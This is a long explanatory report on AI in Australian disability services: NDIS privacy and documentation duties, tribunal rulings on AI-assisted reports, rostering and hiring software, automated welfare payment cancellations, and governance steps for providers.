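- The provider may disclose a participant's personal information to third parties.
- The AI company may process or store the information overseas.
- The provider may not know how the system stores, secures or uses the data.
- The AI may produce inaccurate or misleading content, including content that nobody developed with the participant or their carers.
- The system may make decisions without proper human oversight or clinical judgement.

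The practitioner's existing duties remain. A plan must be person-centred and evidence-informed, reflect the person's needs, and uphold their dignity and privacy. The practitioner must develop it in consultation with the participant, their family, carers, guardian, providers and support workers. These are conditions of registration for specialist behaviour support providers.

The consultation duty is the hardest to meet with a chatbot draft. Given a diagnosis and a list of behaviours, a language model can produce plausible strategies in under a minute, without anyone having asked Marcus why he avoids the bathroom. Even if every strategy is sensible, the practitioner still has to talk to him and to the people who know him. These conversations are better held before drafting, because people shown a finished plan tend to comment on its wording instead of starting from what happened.

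These duties come from the NDIS (Restrictive Practices and Behaviour Support) Rules 2018, which also cover restrictive practices. A plan that describes how to help a person may also describe when workers can restrain or seclude them, and state and territory bodies have their own processes for authorising this. If an AI summary describes a single blow to a door as a pattern of aggression, an official could authorise a restraint for a problem that doesn't exist. The Commission sets no separate AI conditions for plans that include restrictive practices. A careful practitioner would trace each reason for a restraint to a dated incident that a named person saw, and drop any reason they can't trace.

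The Commission also expects providers to de-identify all information appropriately and not to disclose personal information to AI systems. This is difficult because a behaviour support plan is useful only if it contains specific details about one person. Removing Marcus's name may not be enough if the text still gives his age, a rare diagnosis and the small town where he lives. Assistive Tech Australia makes the same point about combinations of details.

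Read strictly, the Commission's expectation also seems to rule out using AI to transcribe a planning meeting, because the tool captures people's voices and names before anyone can remove them, however secure the service is. It would help if the Commission clarified whether it intends this. Until it does, it is safer for practitioners to take their own notes and give a tool only the parts that don't identify anyone.

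The Commission has funded one use of AI that avoids some of these problems. Researchers at three Australian universities built a learning tool that identifies which key elements of a behaviour support plan are present or missing and directs the practitioner to relevant resources, according to the University of Melbourne's *New AI tool to help practitioners deliver high-quality support*. The practitioner still has to write the plan. A tool like this could detect an empty consultation section, but it could not verify that a conversation described in the plan took place.

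### The Code of Conduct, the Practice Standards and privacy

The NDIS Code of Conduct covers all NDIS providers and workers, including sole traders, whether or not they are registered. Section 6(b) requires them to respect the privacy of people with disability. The NDIS Commission warns that giving sensitive personal information to a platform such as ChatGPT without appropriate safeguards may breach this duty. If Marcus's worker pastes his note into her own chatbot account to fix the spelling, she may breach the Code even if the corrected note has no errors.

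The Code also requires workers to provide support with care and skill, and to act with integrity, honesty and transparency. A worker who approves a note without reading it could breach these duties if it contains false statements, even if there is no privacy breach. The Practice Standards also require registered providers to record participants' information accurately and keep it current and confidential. Buying a reputable tool is not enough to meet the accuracy requirement.

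Federal privacy law may also apply. According to *AI in Clinical Practice*, entering a participant's name, diagnosis or history into a public AI tool is a disclosure that engages Australian Privacy Principles 6 (use and disclosure) and 8 (sending information overseas). The post argues that a participant who agreed to ordinary record-keeping almost certainly did not agree to a foreign AI company receiving the record. The argument is sound, though it comes from a provider rather than a regulator. Small providers outside the Privacy Act must still follow the Code.

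Providers shouldn't assume that participants will agree to AI note-taking. Meers and colleagues sorted public attitudes to the tools into four groups: enthusiasts, cautious adopters, pragmatists and the resistant. Marcus might need pictures and a short demonstration to understand that a phone is recording him. If he refuses, the worker can type the note herself, and his refusal should not affect his support.

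### Two rulings on AI-assisted reports

The Administrative Review Tribunal has accepted AI drafting in principle but has criticised reports whose authors could not account for them. In *Butler and National Disability Insurance Agency* (2025), a participant wanted to increase a $202,000 support package. The agency objected that practitioners had used AI to produce reports without adequate quality control.

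Madden's legal blog post *NDIS* (2025) reproduces the key passage. The tribunal did not object to practitioners using AI to write up observations and assessments they had made personally, but held that the practitioner must be "responsible and accountable for the content of a report". It found the evidence of the two practitioners who had used AI of little help and affirmed the NDIA's decision.

One of them had described the participant's location as rural, although the participant lived in an urban area, and could not explain why. She also could not satisfactorily explain whether anyone had checked all the citations. The report described the requested supports as the "minimum necessary", but she did not remember using those words. She thought the AI program might have added them, or her supervisor might have done so without telling her.

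Both practitioners also appeared to have relied entirely on material from the participant and had limited contact with her by video or phone. A report with these weaknesses might have failed even if it had been written without AI. But the uncertainty over "minimum necessary" was especially damaging because the phrase concerned how much support the participant needed, which was the question before the tribunal.

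In a second case, which the Australian Financial Review described as a $1.6 million claim, the tribunal found that a behaviour support worker had used AI to "generate ideas" for a report. The report cited one journal article that does not exist and cited another incorrectly (Karp, 2025, *NDIS Report*). Using AI only for ideas still risks false references if the AI supplies sources with those ideas.

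Both findings concern evidence in funding disputes, not professional discipline, so a practitioner could still face separate action. Barry Nguyen, founder of an AI documentation company, argues in the Australian Physiotherapy Association's *AI and accountability in physiotherapy* that unverified AI content could breach physiotherapists' professional code, and that errors affecting funding could breach the NDIS Code. But the participant in *Butler* had already lost her appeal, partly because of reports others had written for her.

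### The tribunal's rules on disclosure

The Administrative Review Tribunal (2026) issued a practice direction on generative AI on 20 August. It covers everyone involved in a case, including participants who represent themselves, and applies to cases already under way.

Anyone who uses generative AI to prepare material must check it independently against the facts, evidence or law, and must not rely only on the tool to check its own output. They remain responsible for the material and must be able to explain how they used the tool. An expert's report should contain the expert's own opinion and reasoning. Nobody may use AI to make up, exaggerate, change or add to a person's evidence.

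A witness must disclose AI use if a tool summarised or analysed information that the witness relies on for a fact or opinion. The same applies to AI translations of evidence. The disclosure can be brief, but it should come near the beginning of the document and identify the tool, where the person used it and how they checked the output. If someone breaks the rules, the tribunal can ask for corrections or an explanation, or give unreliable material less weight or none.

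The tribunal is more flexible than the Commission about private information. It allows people to enter protected information into a private AI tool if they are satisfied that the information will stay confidential and that safeguards will prevent sharing. For a public tool, they must be satisfied that entering the information is lawful, authorised and consistent with all their obligations.

These rules are sensible, but a witness can disclose only the AI use she knows about. Suppose an occupational therapist reads 60 of Marcus's shift notes and writes her report without AI. If software drafted the notes and nobody labelled them, she may unknowingly repeat its errors, and she has no AI use of her own to disclose. A short label on each note, giving the worker's name and whether she checked the draft, would let the therapist ask that worker about it.

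### Checking Marcus's note

The worker should check the draft while she still remembers the shift. The table separates what she can verify from questions for a clinician and questions for Marcus.

| Draft statement | Check against the dictation | Clinical judgement | Ask Marcus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ate dinner independently | The soup was thickened, he coughed twice and she stopped the meal | Does his mealtime plan need to change? | Did swallowing hurt or feel different? |
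| Became aggressive when prompted to shower | He hit the door once while the fan was on | Does noise explain what he did? | What bothered him about the bathroom? |
| Showered after 20 minutes | She turned off the fan and washed his back and hair | How much help does he usually need? | Is he happy with how she helps? |
| Self-administered his medication | She handed him the tablets | Could he manage them safely alone? | Would he like to try? |
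| No health concerns | Nothing she dictated supports this | Does the coughing need urgent attention? | How did he feel afterwards? |

She can then replace the draft with something like this:

> Marcus ate thickened soup and coughed twice. I stopped the meal and sat him upright, and he settled. He did not want to enter the bathroom while the fan was on, and he hit the door once. I turned the fan off. After 20 minutes he showered, and I washed his back and hair. I handed him his tablets and he took them. I think the fan noise upset him. I have told my supervisor about the coughing.

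The corrected note is longer, and it is clear that the worker is guessing about the fan. She leaves it to a speech pathologist to decide whether Marcus can swallow safely, and to the behaviour support practitioner to decide whether hitting a door is a behaviour of concern. Both need her observations to make those decisions.

If the tool keeps the recording, a supervisor can compare it with the note later, but the provider then holds audio about Marcus's body and home. Deleting the recording quickly protects his privacy, but nobody can then repeat the worker's check that evening, so that check becomes more important. Before recording starts, the provider should tell Marcus whether it will keep the recording or delete it quickly.

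Marcus may give a different explanation. If he points to a picture of a bed to show that he was tired, the worker should write this beside her guess about the noise. The practitioner can then try leaving the fan off one evening and offering an earlier shower another evening.

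## AI in hiring, rostering and employment services

The provider's hiring and rostering determine which workers support Marcus, and software can influence both. An earlier shower is little use to him if the next worker has never learned how to help him eat safely. People with disability also encounter hiring software when they apply for jobs, and those on unemployment payments can lose their income through an automated compliance system.

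### How software chooses workers

A screening tool first extracts details such as licences, past jobs and availability from each application. It removes anyone who fails a condition the employer set, such as holding a driver's licence. It then ranks the remaining applicants, using either points the employer chose or a model's estimate of who most resembles people the employer hired before. Some products also interview applicants by chatbot or recorded video and score the answers.

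Suppose 80 people apply and the manager reads only the top 10 applications. She can reject a poor candidate on the shortlist, but she won't see a good candidate ranked 35th who lost points for spending two years out of paid work to care for her brother. The employer can look for such mistakes by having someone read 10 of the other 70 applications, chosen at random, without seeing the ranks.

None of this replaces the NDIS worker screening check, which is a legal clearance. A government unit in each state or territory assesses whether a person poses a risk to people with disability, then clears or excludes that person, according to *The NDIS Worker Screening Check*, a guide from the software vendor CareMaster. Registered providers may use only cleared workers in "risk-assessed" roles. Unregistered providers and participants who manage their own funding can ask for a clearance but don't have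 to, as CareMaster's *Risk Assessment for NDIS Providers* explains. An applicant whom the software ranks first still needs the clearance if the role requires it. Clearance doesn't show that a worker has the knowledge a role needs, such as an understanding of swallowing difficulties.

After hiring, a matching tool compares workers with participants on factors such as language, gender, experience and location, and gives each pairing a score. In a single score, strength on one factor can make up for failure on another. If a woman wants only female workers to shower her and the tool counts this as 10 points, a man who lives nearby and speaks her language could outscore every woman on the list. The provider should enter her request as a condition that no score can outweigh.

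Rostering software assigns workers to shifts by searching for the combination with the lowest cost or the least travel that satisfies every rule the provider has entered.

Some systems also score workers after the shift, based on arrival times, late notes, cancelled shifts and participants' ratings. The score may affect who gets the next shift. A worker with five ratings of 5 and one rating of 1 averages 4.3, so she would lose work under a cut-off of 4.5 even though five of six participants gave her full marks. If she stays 20 minutes late because a participant is coughing, she may also lose points for reaching the next house late.

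### A roster that saves 30 minutes

In an invented example, a provider has two shifts to fill at 5:30 one evening. Marcus needs dinner, and his mealtime plan requires a worker trained in swallowing support. Ruth needs help with a shower. Of the two workers, Nadia and Tom, only Nadia has the swallowing training. The table shows each worker's travel time in minutes.

| | To Marcus | To Ruth |
|---|---|---|
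| Nadia | 25 | 10 |
| Tom | 5 | 20 |

Sending Nadia to Marcus and Tom to Ruth takes 45 minutes of travel. The other way round takes 15, so the software sends Tom to Marcus. The calculation is:

Minimise the sum of t(i, j) × x(i, j)

Here t(i, j) is the travel time from worker i to shift j, and x(i, j) is 1 if that worker takes the shift and 0 if not. The provider has entered two rules, that every shift needs one worker and that nobody can work two shifts at once. Tom's roster satisfies both. The missing rule is that x(i, j) must be 0 whenever worker i lacks training that shift j requires.

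The provider could easily have left this out. Marcus's swallowing needs may be in a speech pathologist's PDF, while the roster entry says only "meal preparation". Adding the rule would then have no effect unless someone also recorded the requirement against his shifts and kept the workers' training records up to date.

The training has to be an absolute condition because it keeps a man from choking. If the provider treated it as a preference, with a penalty equal to 20 minutes of travel for sending an untrained worker, Tom's roster would score 35 and Nadia's 45, so Tom would still get the shift. A penalty of 40 would fix this evening's roster, but it would fail on any evening when sending the untrained worker saved more than 40 minutes.

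Under this rule, the software will leave Marcus's dinner shift unfilled if Nadia is ill, but he still has to eat. The coordinator then needs to find another trained worker, perhaps from another provider, or ask his speech pathologist what he can safely have in the meantime. The software should show her the gap early in the day and must not silently drop the rule to fill it.

The rostering coordinator should notice the problem first, because she approves the roster and can see the training records. But if she approves 200 shifts in an afternoon, she will probably miss it unless the software shows the training requirement beside the worker's name. Marcus's supervisor, who knows his mealtime plan, is a second check. Tom may be the last check, when he arrives and finds a tin of thickener on the bench.

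Tom should not start the meal. The NDIS Code of Conduct requires him to work safely and competently and to act on safety concerns. His right under work safety law to refuse dangerous work is less help, because it concerns serious risks to the worker, and here Marcus is the one at risk. Tom also cannot simply leave, since Marcus may be unsafe alone. He can stay, hold off on food and drink, and ring the coordinator, who can reassign the shift. The provider should have told him beforehand that he may do this without losing pay or points.

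### The New South Wales law on digital work systems

New South Wales is the first Australian state to regulate the safety risks of workplace AI specifically, according to *New AI related changes to NSW Work Health and Safety laws*, a summary by the law firm Mallesons. The Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Act became law on 18 February 2026, but most of it did not take effect then. The Act defines a digital work system as "an algorithm, artificial intelligence, automation or online platform". Mondaq's *New WHS Responsibilities For 'Digital Work Systems' In 2026*, which lawyers wrote before the bill passed, suggests that automated rostering and performance-tracking software probably qualify.

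An employer will have to ensure, as far as is reasonably practicable, that its use of these systems does not put workers' health and safety at risk. A new section 21A applies the same duty to how a system allocates work and requires the employer to consider four risks. The table lists these risks from NSW Parliament's *Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Bill 2026* (2026), with invented examples added.

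| Risk | How it could arise in disability support |
|---|---|
| Excessive or unreasonable workloads | The software gives one worker six hoist transfers in a row because the participants live close together |
| Excessive or unreasonable performance metrics | A worker loses points for staying with someone who is unwell |
| Excessive or unreasonable monitoring or surveillance | A phone app records a worker's location on her days off |
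| Unlawful discrimination | A worker whose epilepsy rules out night shifts also gets fewer day shifts |

An employer can't answer a safety complaint by blaming the software or its supplier, according to Mondaq's *Artificial Intelligence And Workplace Safety*. The employer may use a supplier's help to assess the risks. But Mondaq's *NSW Government Bulletin*, which is about government agencies, advises that an inspector will want evidence that the agency considered the risks itself.

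Section 21A protects workers, so it would not directly cover Tom's roster, where the danger is to Marcus. The state's older safety law already requires a business to protect other people from risks its work creates. A provider that sends an untrained worker to a man who may choke could breach that duty.

According to SafeWork NSW's summary, *Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Act 2026 (Amendment Act)*, union officials who hold a safety entry permit and suspect a breach will also be able to require reasonable assistance to access and inspect a relevant digital work system, with between 48 hours' and 14 days' notice. SafeWork NSW's *Development of the Digital Work Systems Guidelines* explains that permit holders could already inspect such systems, and that the power to require help is new. Help matters because an official looking at a roster on a screen can't see how the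 software produced it. A company that refuses to help may face a fine of up to $66,770.

Business groups fear that officials will get access to emails, payroll and personnel files. Disability providers have a further reason for concern, because a roster may show where a participant lives, what care she needs and when she is alone. Mallesons notes that an employer does not have to give assistance that would break another federal or state law. The guidelines would still be clearer if they told providers to hide participants' names and addresses wherever these aren't needed for the inspection.

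Other critics doubt that the new duty was necessary. Celia Antonovsky, who chairs the Australian Institute of Health and Safety, said in comments published by Mondaq that fatigue and psychological injury are the same risks whether a person or a machine assigns the work. She is right about the injuries, but the government replied that it wanted to put the existing duty "beyond doubt". That has some value when a manager may sincerely believe that the supplier is responsible for the roster.

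Only the provisions that let SafeWork NSW prepare its guidelines have started. The regulator planned two rounds of targeted consultation, then four to six weeks of public consultation on a draft. The remaining provisions can't start until at least a month after the regulator publishes the final guidelines, so workers will wait at least two months from the day the draft appears. The state's opposition has promised to repeal the changes if it wins the next election.

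National rules may follow. A review of Australia's model safety laws, released on 19 October 2026, called for a national strategy on AI that covers surveillance and work allocation, according to ACTU's *Unions back major safety overhaul to keep up with new workplace risks* (2026), a statement from the country's main union body. The Human Technology Institute has separately proposed requiring all workplace monitoring to be "fair and reasonable" and letting workers take complaints to the Fair Work Commission, the national workplace tribunal. According to Information Age's *AI ‘supercharging’ surveillance of Australian workers*, the institute found that most workers don't know how closely their employers watch them, and a support worker can't complain about an app's score if she doesn't know the app is scoring her.

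### The NDIS Commission's risk engine

The NDIS Commission has been planning to score providers and workers for risk itself. iTnews' *NDIS Commission to have a new intelligent risk engine by August* reported from procurement documents that a "risk engine" would combine many indicators into "automated, explainable risk scores and risk tiers". It is meant to identify the providers, workers, participants and networks with the greatest risk of harm, poor quality, fraud or breaking the rules. The Commission expected the essential features between May and August 2026 and the final handover by May 2027.

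The documents describe the engine as decision support, not an "automated enforcement system", so an official would decide whether to investigate a worker or inspect a provider. The score could still determine which files the official opens first and whether she opens some of them at all.

The Commission has good reason to want help with sorting, because it reported 29,054 complaints in 2023–24, about 80 a day, compared with 1,422 in all of 2018–19. But the Australian National Audit Office found that the Commission had no regulatory risk framework to guide its decisions. To weight the indicators sensibly, the Commission has to decide how serious a missed dose of medication is compared with a false invoice, or the analysts who build the engine will decide for it.

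A high risk score can also lead to inspections whose results seem to confirm it. Suppose two providers each have 20 faults, and every inspection finds two. If a high score leads the Commission to inspect one provider four times and the other once, it will find eight faults at the first and two at the second. Feeding those results back into the engine would make the first provider look four times as risky, although both have the same number of faults. The Commission can guard against this by inspecting some low-scoring providers at random.

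A provider that reports every fall and medication error may look more dangerous than one that hides them, so a badly designed score would penalise honest reporting. Scores could also harm an individual worker, for example if a complaint about a colleague with the same name ends up on her record. An "explainable" score helps her only if the Commission shows her the explanation and corrects the mistake.

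abilityNEWS drew attention to the inclusion of participants, and argued that attaching a hidden risk score to a person with disability is a serious step. The purpose may be protective, since a participant with one provider, no family and several injuries needs someone to visit. But the engine also looks for fraud. The Commission should keep these purposes apart, so that a participant who needs checking for her own safety doesn't come under suspicion because of it.

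### Disability bias in hiring tools

The clearest experiment on hiring bias against people with disability, *Identifying and Improving Disability Bias in GPT-Based Resume Screening* (2024), slightly predates the current models. Glazko and colleagues at the University of Washington took a real CV and made versions with added disability-related achievements, including an award and a scholarship. They asked GPT-4 to rank each version against the original for an actual research job. The enhanced CV had everything in the original and more, so it should have come first every time. It did so in only about a quarter of 60 trials.

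When the researchers instructed the chatbot to avoid ableist bias, the enhanced CV came first in 37 of 60 trials. This was a large improvement overall, but the instruction barely helped CVs that mentioned autism or depression. If a supplier says it has told its system not to discriminate, the provider should ask for test results.

*ABLEIST* (Phutane, Jung and colleagues, 2025) tested six language models on 2,820 invented hiring scenarios. The models produced more harmful statements about candidates with disability than about other candidates. Some statements, for example, treated a candidate as an inspiration or a token. The study didn't examine employers' hiring decisions, so it can't show how many people missed out on jobs.

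Bias can also enter through the interview, because an automated transcript is a poor basis for judging someone whose speech the software can't recognise. In March 2025 the American Civil Liberties Union filed a complaint on behalf of a deaf Indigenous woman who had sought a promotion at the software company Intuit. She said the company refused her request for human captioning in a video interview on HireVue's platform, and that she was later advised to practise "active listening". Both companies rejected the allegations, and HireVue said Intuit had not used its AI assessment.

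Australian research has produced similar findings, though it is mostly qualitative. *Algorithm-Facilitated Discrimination* (Sheard, 2025), by a legal researcher at the University of Melbourne, draws on interviews with people who use or know about AI hiring systems. It identifies risks in the training data, the systems' design and the way employers use them. Applicants without reliable internet access or digital skills may also fail an online process before anyone considers whether they can do the job.

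The Merit Protection Commissioner, who reviews promotions in the Australian public service, overturned 11 decisions from one recruitment round at Services Australia that had relied on automated assessments. These cases concerned merit, not disability discrimination, but they show that a review can find good candidates whom an automated process missed.

None of this research measures how often Australian employers' tools unfairly reject people with disability. Employers could measure this more cheaply than outside researchers by submitting paired test applications that differ only in a reference to disability, as Glazko and colleagues did, and comparing how the tools rank them.

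### Mobley v. Workday, and who may be liable

The most important court case on responsibility for hiring software was brought in the United States by Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. He sued Workday, which made the software, rather than the employers that used it. He said he had applied for more than 100 jobs with these employers and been rejected for every one. One rejection arrived before 2 a.m., less than an hour after he applied.

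In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in northern California let part of his case proceed. She dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination and held that Workday was not an employment agency. But she accepted that it could be liable as the employers' agent if, as he alleged, they had delegated to it their traditional task of screening applicants. The surviving claims alleged disparate impact, meaning that a practice disadvantages a protected group even if nobody intends it to.

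In May 2025 Lin allowed the age discrimination claim to proceed as a collective action on behalf of applicants aged 40 and over, and in July she included people screened through HiredScore, an AI product that Workday had bought. The collective covers only age, so a win for the group would not establish that the software discriminated against people with disability. These rulings did not decide whether the claims were true, and Workday denies discriminating.

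Whether the agent theory applies depends on what the software does. If an employer sets a program to reject everyone without a nursing qualification, the employer has made the choice and the vendor has supplied a filter. If the vendor's model selects the promising applicants and the employer never sees the rest, both may be liable on Lin's reasoning. If the vendor offers captions but the employer refuses to turn them on, the employer is the obvious defendant.

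An Australian court would start from the Disability Discrimination Act 1992, which covers job applicants. An employer can breach it through indirect discrimination, for example with an unreasonable requirement that people with a particular disability can't meet. A timed video interview might be such a requirement for a man who uses a communication device. The Act also reaches anyone who causes, aids or permits someone else's unlawful discrimination. That might include a vendor, but nobody should rely on it until a court has applied it to hiring software. (The EU's duties for high-risk hiring systems won't apply until December 2027.)

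If a vendor agrees to cover the employer's losses, that contract determines who pays in the end, but the employer is still liable to the applicant. The applicant's harder problem is proving what happened, because she usually sees only a short rejection email and knows nothing about the other 79 applicants.

### Automated cancellation of unemployment payments

Job seekers on income support face another automated system, the Targeted Compliance Framework. It requires many of them to complete tasks such as attending appointments and applying for jobs. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) sets the policy, outsourced employment services providers set most of the tasks, and Services Australia reduces or cancels payments.

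A person who misses a task without a valid reason may get a demerit. If she gets five demerits and is assessed as capable of meeting her requirements, she enters the penalty zone. She then loses one week's payment for the first failure without a reasonable excuse and two weeks' payment for the second. After the third, her payment is cancelled, and she must wait four weeks and apply again. Those four weeks would cost a single person who can work less than 15 hours a week $1,673 at the August 2025 rate.

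Until April 2022 the law required officials to impose the set penalty if they found no reasonable excuse. Parliament then gave them discretion and required them to consider whether cancellation was right for the person. For example, an official might decide not to cancel a woman's payment because she would lose her room, even though she had no good excuse for missing an appointment. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) found that nobody had changed the computer system to allow for this. It kept cancelling payments automatically, which was unlawful.

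Between April 2022 and July 2024, 985 unlawful cancellations affected 964 people. Another 45 people lost payments automatically, under a different section of the law, after DEWR's secretary had ordered a pause. This brings the total to 1,009 people, the figure Information Age reported.

DEWR had draft legal advice about the risk in March 2024 but did not pause the cancellations until July. According to InnovationAus' *Compliance tech automated unlawful payment cancellations*, the Ombudsman concluded that the department had apparently chosen "to pass the risk of the consequences" to job seekers. Parliament had also required the secretary to establish a Digital Protections Framework to guard against problems with automation, but the secretary had still not done so by August 2025, three years later. The department accepted all the recommendations in the Ombudsman's first report, according to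 DEWR's *Secretary’s statement in response to the Ombudsman’s report* (2025).

A second report, the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), examined compensation and the decisions that led to the cancellations. By 1 December 2025, 604 people had received $872,963.80, an average of about $1,445 each. The Ombudsman judged the compensation process unfair because people who wanted more money had to track down old records to fix the government's mistake. People who had since lost their homes would have struggled to find those records.

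First Nations people made up 46% of those affected, compared with 16% of people in the employment program over a similar period. About 24% of those affected had at least one recorded vulnerability, such as mental illness, cognitive impairment or homelessness. The 24% figure is not a count of people with disability, and it probably misses people who never told a provider about a condition.

The Ombudsman also criticised the automatic suspension of payments in the penalty zone because it makes it harder for people to challenge a penalty. The Ombudsman recommended that people ideally have five days to get back in touch or give a reason before a suspension takes effect. Officials had overturned many employment providers' decisions, but DEWR's action against providers did not seem to match the number of mistakes. Without better oversight, a provider can repeat an error and leave each job seeker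 to contest it.

The framework covers people in disability employment services if their payment comes with compulsory tasks. Inclusive Employment Australia replaced the Disability Employment Services program in November 2025, but the change does not release anyone from these tasks. People who join voluntarily, including many on the Disability Support Pension, do not face the same penalties. A man with an intellectual disability can therefore have his JobSeeker Payment cancelled, while another with the same disability and employment provider can't lose his income this way because he receives the pension.

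For people with obligations, the most useful safeguard is a task list they can complete. If a provider texts appointment times to a woman who can't read them, she is likely to miss the appointments and get a demerit. The official who later considers a penalty can recognise the problem only if the provider recorded how she communicates, but the Ombudsman found that providers gave Services Australia too little information.

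The 1,009 cases may be a small part of the problem. The Ombudsman's second report noted concerns about cancellations under section 42AM, the provision behind the 45 later cases. It cited a Guardian article's estimate that more than 300,000 people had had their payments illegally cancelled, a figure the Ombudsman had not investigated.

On 19 October 2026, DEWR's secretary announced that payment cancellations would resume a week later. The Antipoverty Centre (2026) said in *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations* that more than 80,000 payments had been cancelled in a single year before the pause. It issued the statement with other groups, including Inclusion Australia, which represents people with intellectual disability. The groups argued that DEWR had not shown how it would prevent unfair and unlawful decisions, and doubted that it and Services Australia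 could handle the extra calls. Wardley (2026) reported in *Payment cancellations hitting local welfare recipients hard its claimed* that by 27 October members of the Australian Unemployed Workers' Union were joining a protest campaign. A person whose payment stops while the phone lines are busy may be unable to reach the official who could restore it.

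## How a provider keeps named people in charge of AI-assisted decisions

A disability provider chooses the software its staff use to write plans, notes and rosters, and it can decide in advance who checks the results and who may switch the software off. It can't change the NDIA's budget method or restore a cancelled payment.

### Legal duties and voluntary guidance

Most of a provider's legal duties predate chatbots. Besides the NDIS Code of Conduct and the Practice Standards, registered providers must follow the Australian Government's *National Disability Insurance Scheme (Incident Management and Reportable Incidents) Rules 2018*, which set out how to record, investigate and report harm. The rules don't mention AI, but they apply equally to omissions in AI-drafted and handwritten plans.

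The advice specific to AI is voluntary. *Guidance for AI adoption* (2025), from the federal government's National Artificial Intelligence Centre, has a short version for organisations new to AI and a longer one for risky uses. A provider doesn't break the law merely by ignoring it. But if someone is hurt, a negligence claim may depend on whether the provider took reasonable steps, and the provider would have trouble explaining why it skipped precautions the government had published.

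British guidance is no more binding. Sutton Council's *Artificial intelligence (AI) in adult social care*, a manual for staff in London, says there is no statutory guidance on AI in adult social care but professional standards still apply. The NHS's *Social care guide*, a website for organisations buying AI, labels each item as a legal requirement or best practice. The table uses the same labels for ten steps an Australian provider could take.

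| Step | Who acts | What goes on record | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. List every tool | Operations manager | An entry for each use | Guidance |
| 2. Rank uses by possible harm | Manager, clinician, worker and participant | The rank and the reason for it | Guidance |
| 3. Prohibit some uses | Senior managers | A written policy | Partly law, through the Code's privacy duty |
| 4. Name responsible people | Chief executive | Names, deputies and powers | Guidance, except that registered providers must name someone to report serious incidents |
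| 5. Test before use | The tool's owner | Pass mark, results and approval | Guidance |
| 6. Record each decision | The person who signs | Draft, final version and reasons | Partly law, because registered providers must keep accurate records |
| 7. Allow overrides | Any worker on shift | The change and the reason | Partly law, because workers must act on safety concerns |
| 8. Monitor | Quality manager | Audit results and near misses | Partly law, because registered providers must collect incident statistics |
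| 9. Stop the tool | The tool's owner or the on-call manager | Time, reason and replacement process | Guidance, though continuing with a dangerous tool could breach the Code |
| 10. Repair the harm | Incident manager | A full incident record | Law for registered providers |

### Finding the tools and ranking their uses

A list based on invoices will leave out free chatbots. *The responsible use of Generative AI in adult social care* (Institute for Ethics in AI, 2025) reports that care workers said they used tools such as ChatGPT to write care plans and meeting notes. This was especially common among workers whose first language wasn't English. Some also asked a chatbot what might be causing a person's symptoms.

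The manager should ask staff which AI tools they use, without threatening to discipline them, and offer an approved tool for the same work. *Emerging AI issues and trends in adult social care* (Lacey, 2026), a briefing for the British charity Social Care Institute for Excellence, reports warnings from people in the sector that a ban may lead to unmanaged use. Lacey wrote it after six discussions with suppliers and sector bodies and a meeting attended by 54 people. It isn't a formal study, but the warning is plausible, because a worker who relies on a chatbot to write clear English may respond to a ban by using it on her own phone.

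The National Artificial Intelligence Centre suggests recording each tool's purpose, known limits, test results, risks and review dates, and the people accountable for it. These records should include AI features inside other products, since a supplier may add them in an update without anyone at the provider deciding to buy AI. They should also include fixed-rule software, which can roster an untrained worker to support Marcus without using AI.

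The provider should then rank uses rather than products by risk, because staff might use the same chatbot to draft a newsletter and a seizure plan. The National Artificial Intelligence Centre's longer version treats a use as riskier if it significantly affects a person, is hard to contest or runs without real human oversight. Risk also rises when a failure may go unnoticed for a long time. This is a particular problem with support plans, where a missing instruction may do no harm until it is needed months later.

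Many organisations score risk by multiplying likelihood by severity, which can hide the worst cases. On a scale from 1 to 5, a spelling mistake might score 5 for likelihood and 1 for severity, and a lost seizure instruction 1 for likelihood and 5 for severity, so both come to 5. It is better to rank uses of AI by their worst plausible outcome, then by likelihood within each level of severity.

Some uses aren't worth the risk. A reasonable list of prohibitions would include:

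- entering identifiable information about a participant into a public chatbot, which the NDIS Commission already warns against
- asking a chatbot what is wrong with someone who is unwell
- letting software add or extend a restrictive practice
- letting software refuse or withdraw support without a person deciding

### Naming people and testing the tool

Each tool needs an owner who can approve it, restrict it and switch it off, and each decision needs its own responsible person, such as the team leader who signs a support plan. The short version of the National Artificial Intelligence Centre's guidance starts with one senior leader responsible for all AI and leaves naming a person for each system until later. If a tool affects anyone's care, a disability provider should name that person from the start.

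Naming a responsible person often fails because the form lists "the quality team" or someone who would need permission to stop the tool. Overnight care also needs a deputy who answers the phone during the night.

The owner should set the pass mark before seeing any test results. For support plans, a rule that no test draft may lose a life-critical instruction is better than an average score, because a draft can get 49 of 50 details right and lose the one that keeps someone alive. An instruction is life-critical if its absence could kill or seriously injure the participant. The provider can run the tool on old records, with permission or after removing identifying details, and compare each draft with the plan that staff wrote.

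The National Artificial Intelligence Centre advises buyers to ask the supplier for proof of testing and then run their own tests. The person accountable for the tool should approve its use in writing, citing the test results to explain the decision. Tests often miss faults because they use short, typed, tidy records, while real files contain scans, handwriting and several versions of the same document. Staff need to repeat the tests after a significant update.

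### Recording decisions and allowing overrides

People in Lacey's discussions worried that AI summaries blur the distinction between what a person said, what the software inferred and what the practitioner concluded. A provider can keep these apart by saving the source documents, the unedited draft and the signed version, along with the signer's name, the time and a sentence of reasons. Some software replaces the draft when someone approves it, so nobody can later tell whether the software left something out or a person deleted it.

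The signer's reason should refer to something she checked, so that an investigator can verify it. For example, she could write "Compared with epilepsy plan of 4 March, added hourly checks" rather than "Reviewed and approved", which doesn't show what she checked.

Overriding the AI should be easier when the change makes care safer. A night worker who thinks an instruction is missing should be able to restore it at once and ring the on-call manager afterwards. Removing a health instruction should need a clinician's agreement, unless following it would cause immediate harm. Often the software allows an override but the organisation doesn't, for instance because only a manager who leaves at five can edit the plan.

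### Monitoring, stopping and repairing

The quality manager should look at what went wrong as well as the time saved, which is easy to measure. Complaints, near misses and corrections by night staff are useful, especially if several concern the same kind of mistake. She also needs to measure how many errors the human reviewers catch.

The provider should decide in advance which errors will make it stop using a tool. It is sensible to suspend AI drafting of support plans the same day if even one life-critical instruction is lost, but not over a misspelt street name. The National Artificial Intelligence Centre also recommends keeping another way to do critical work. For support plans, this means every house keeps the last approved plan where staff can open it without the tool. Otherwise managers may leave a faulty system running because switching it off would leave workers without plans.

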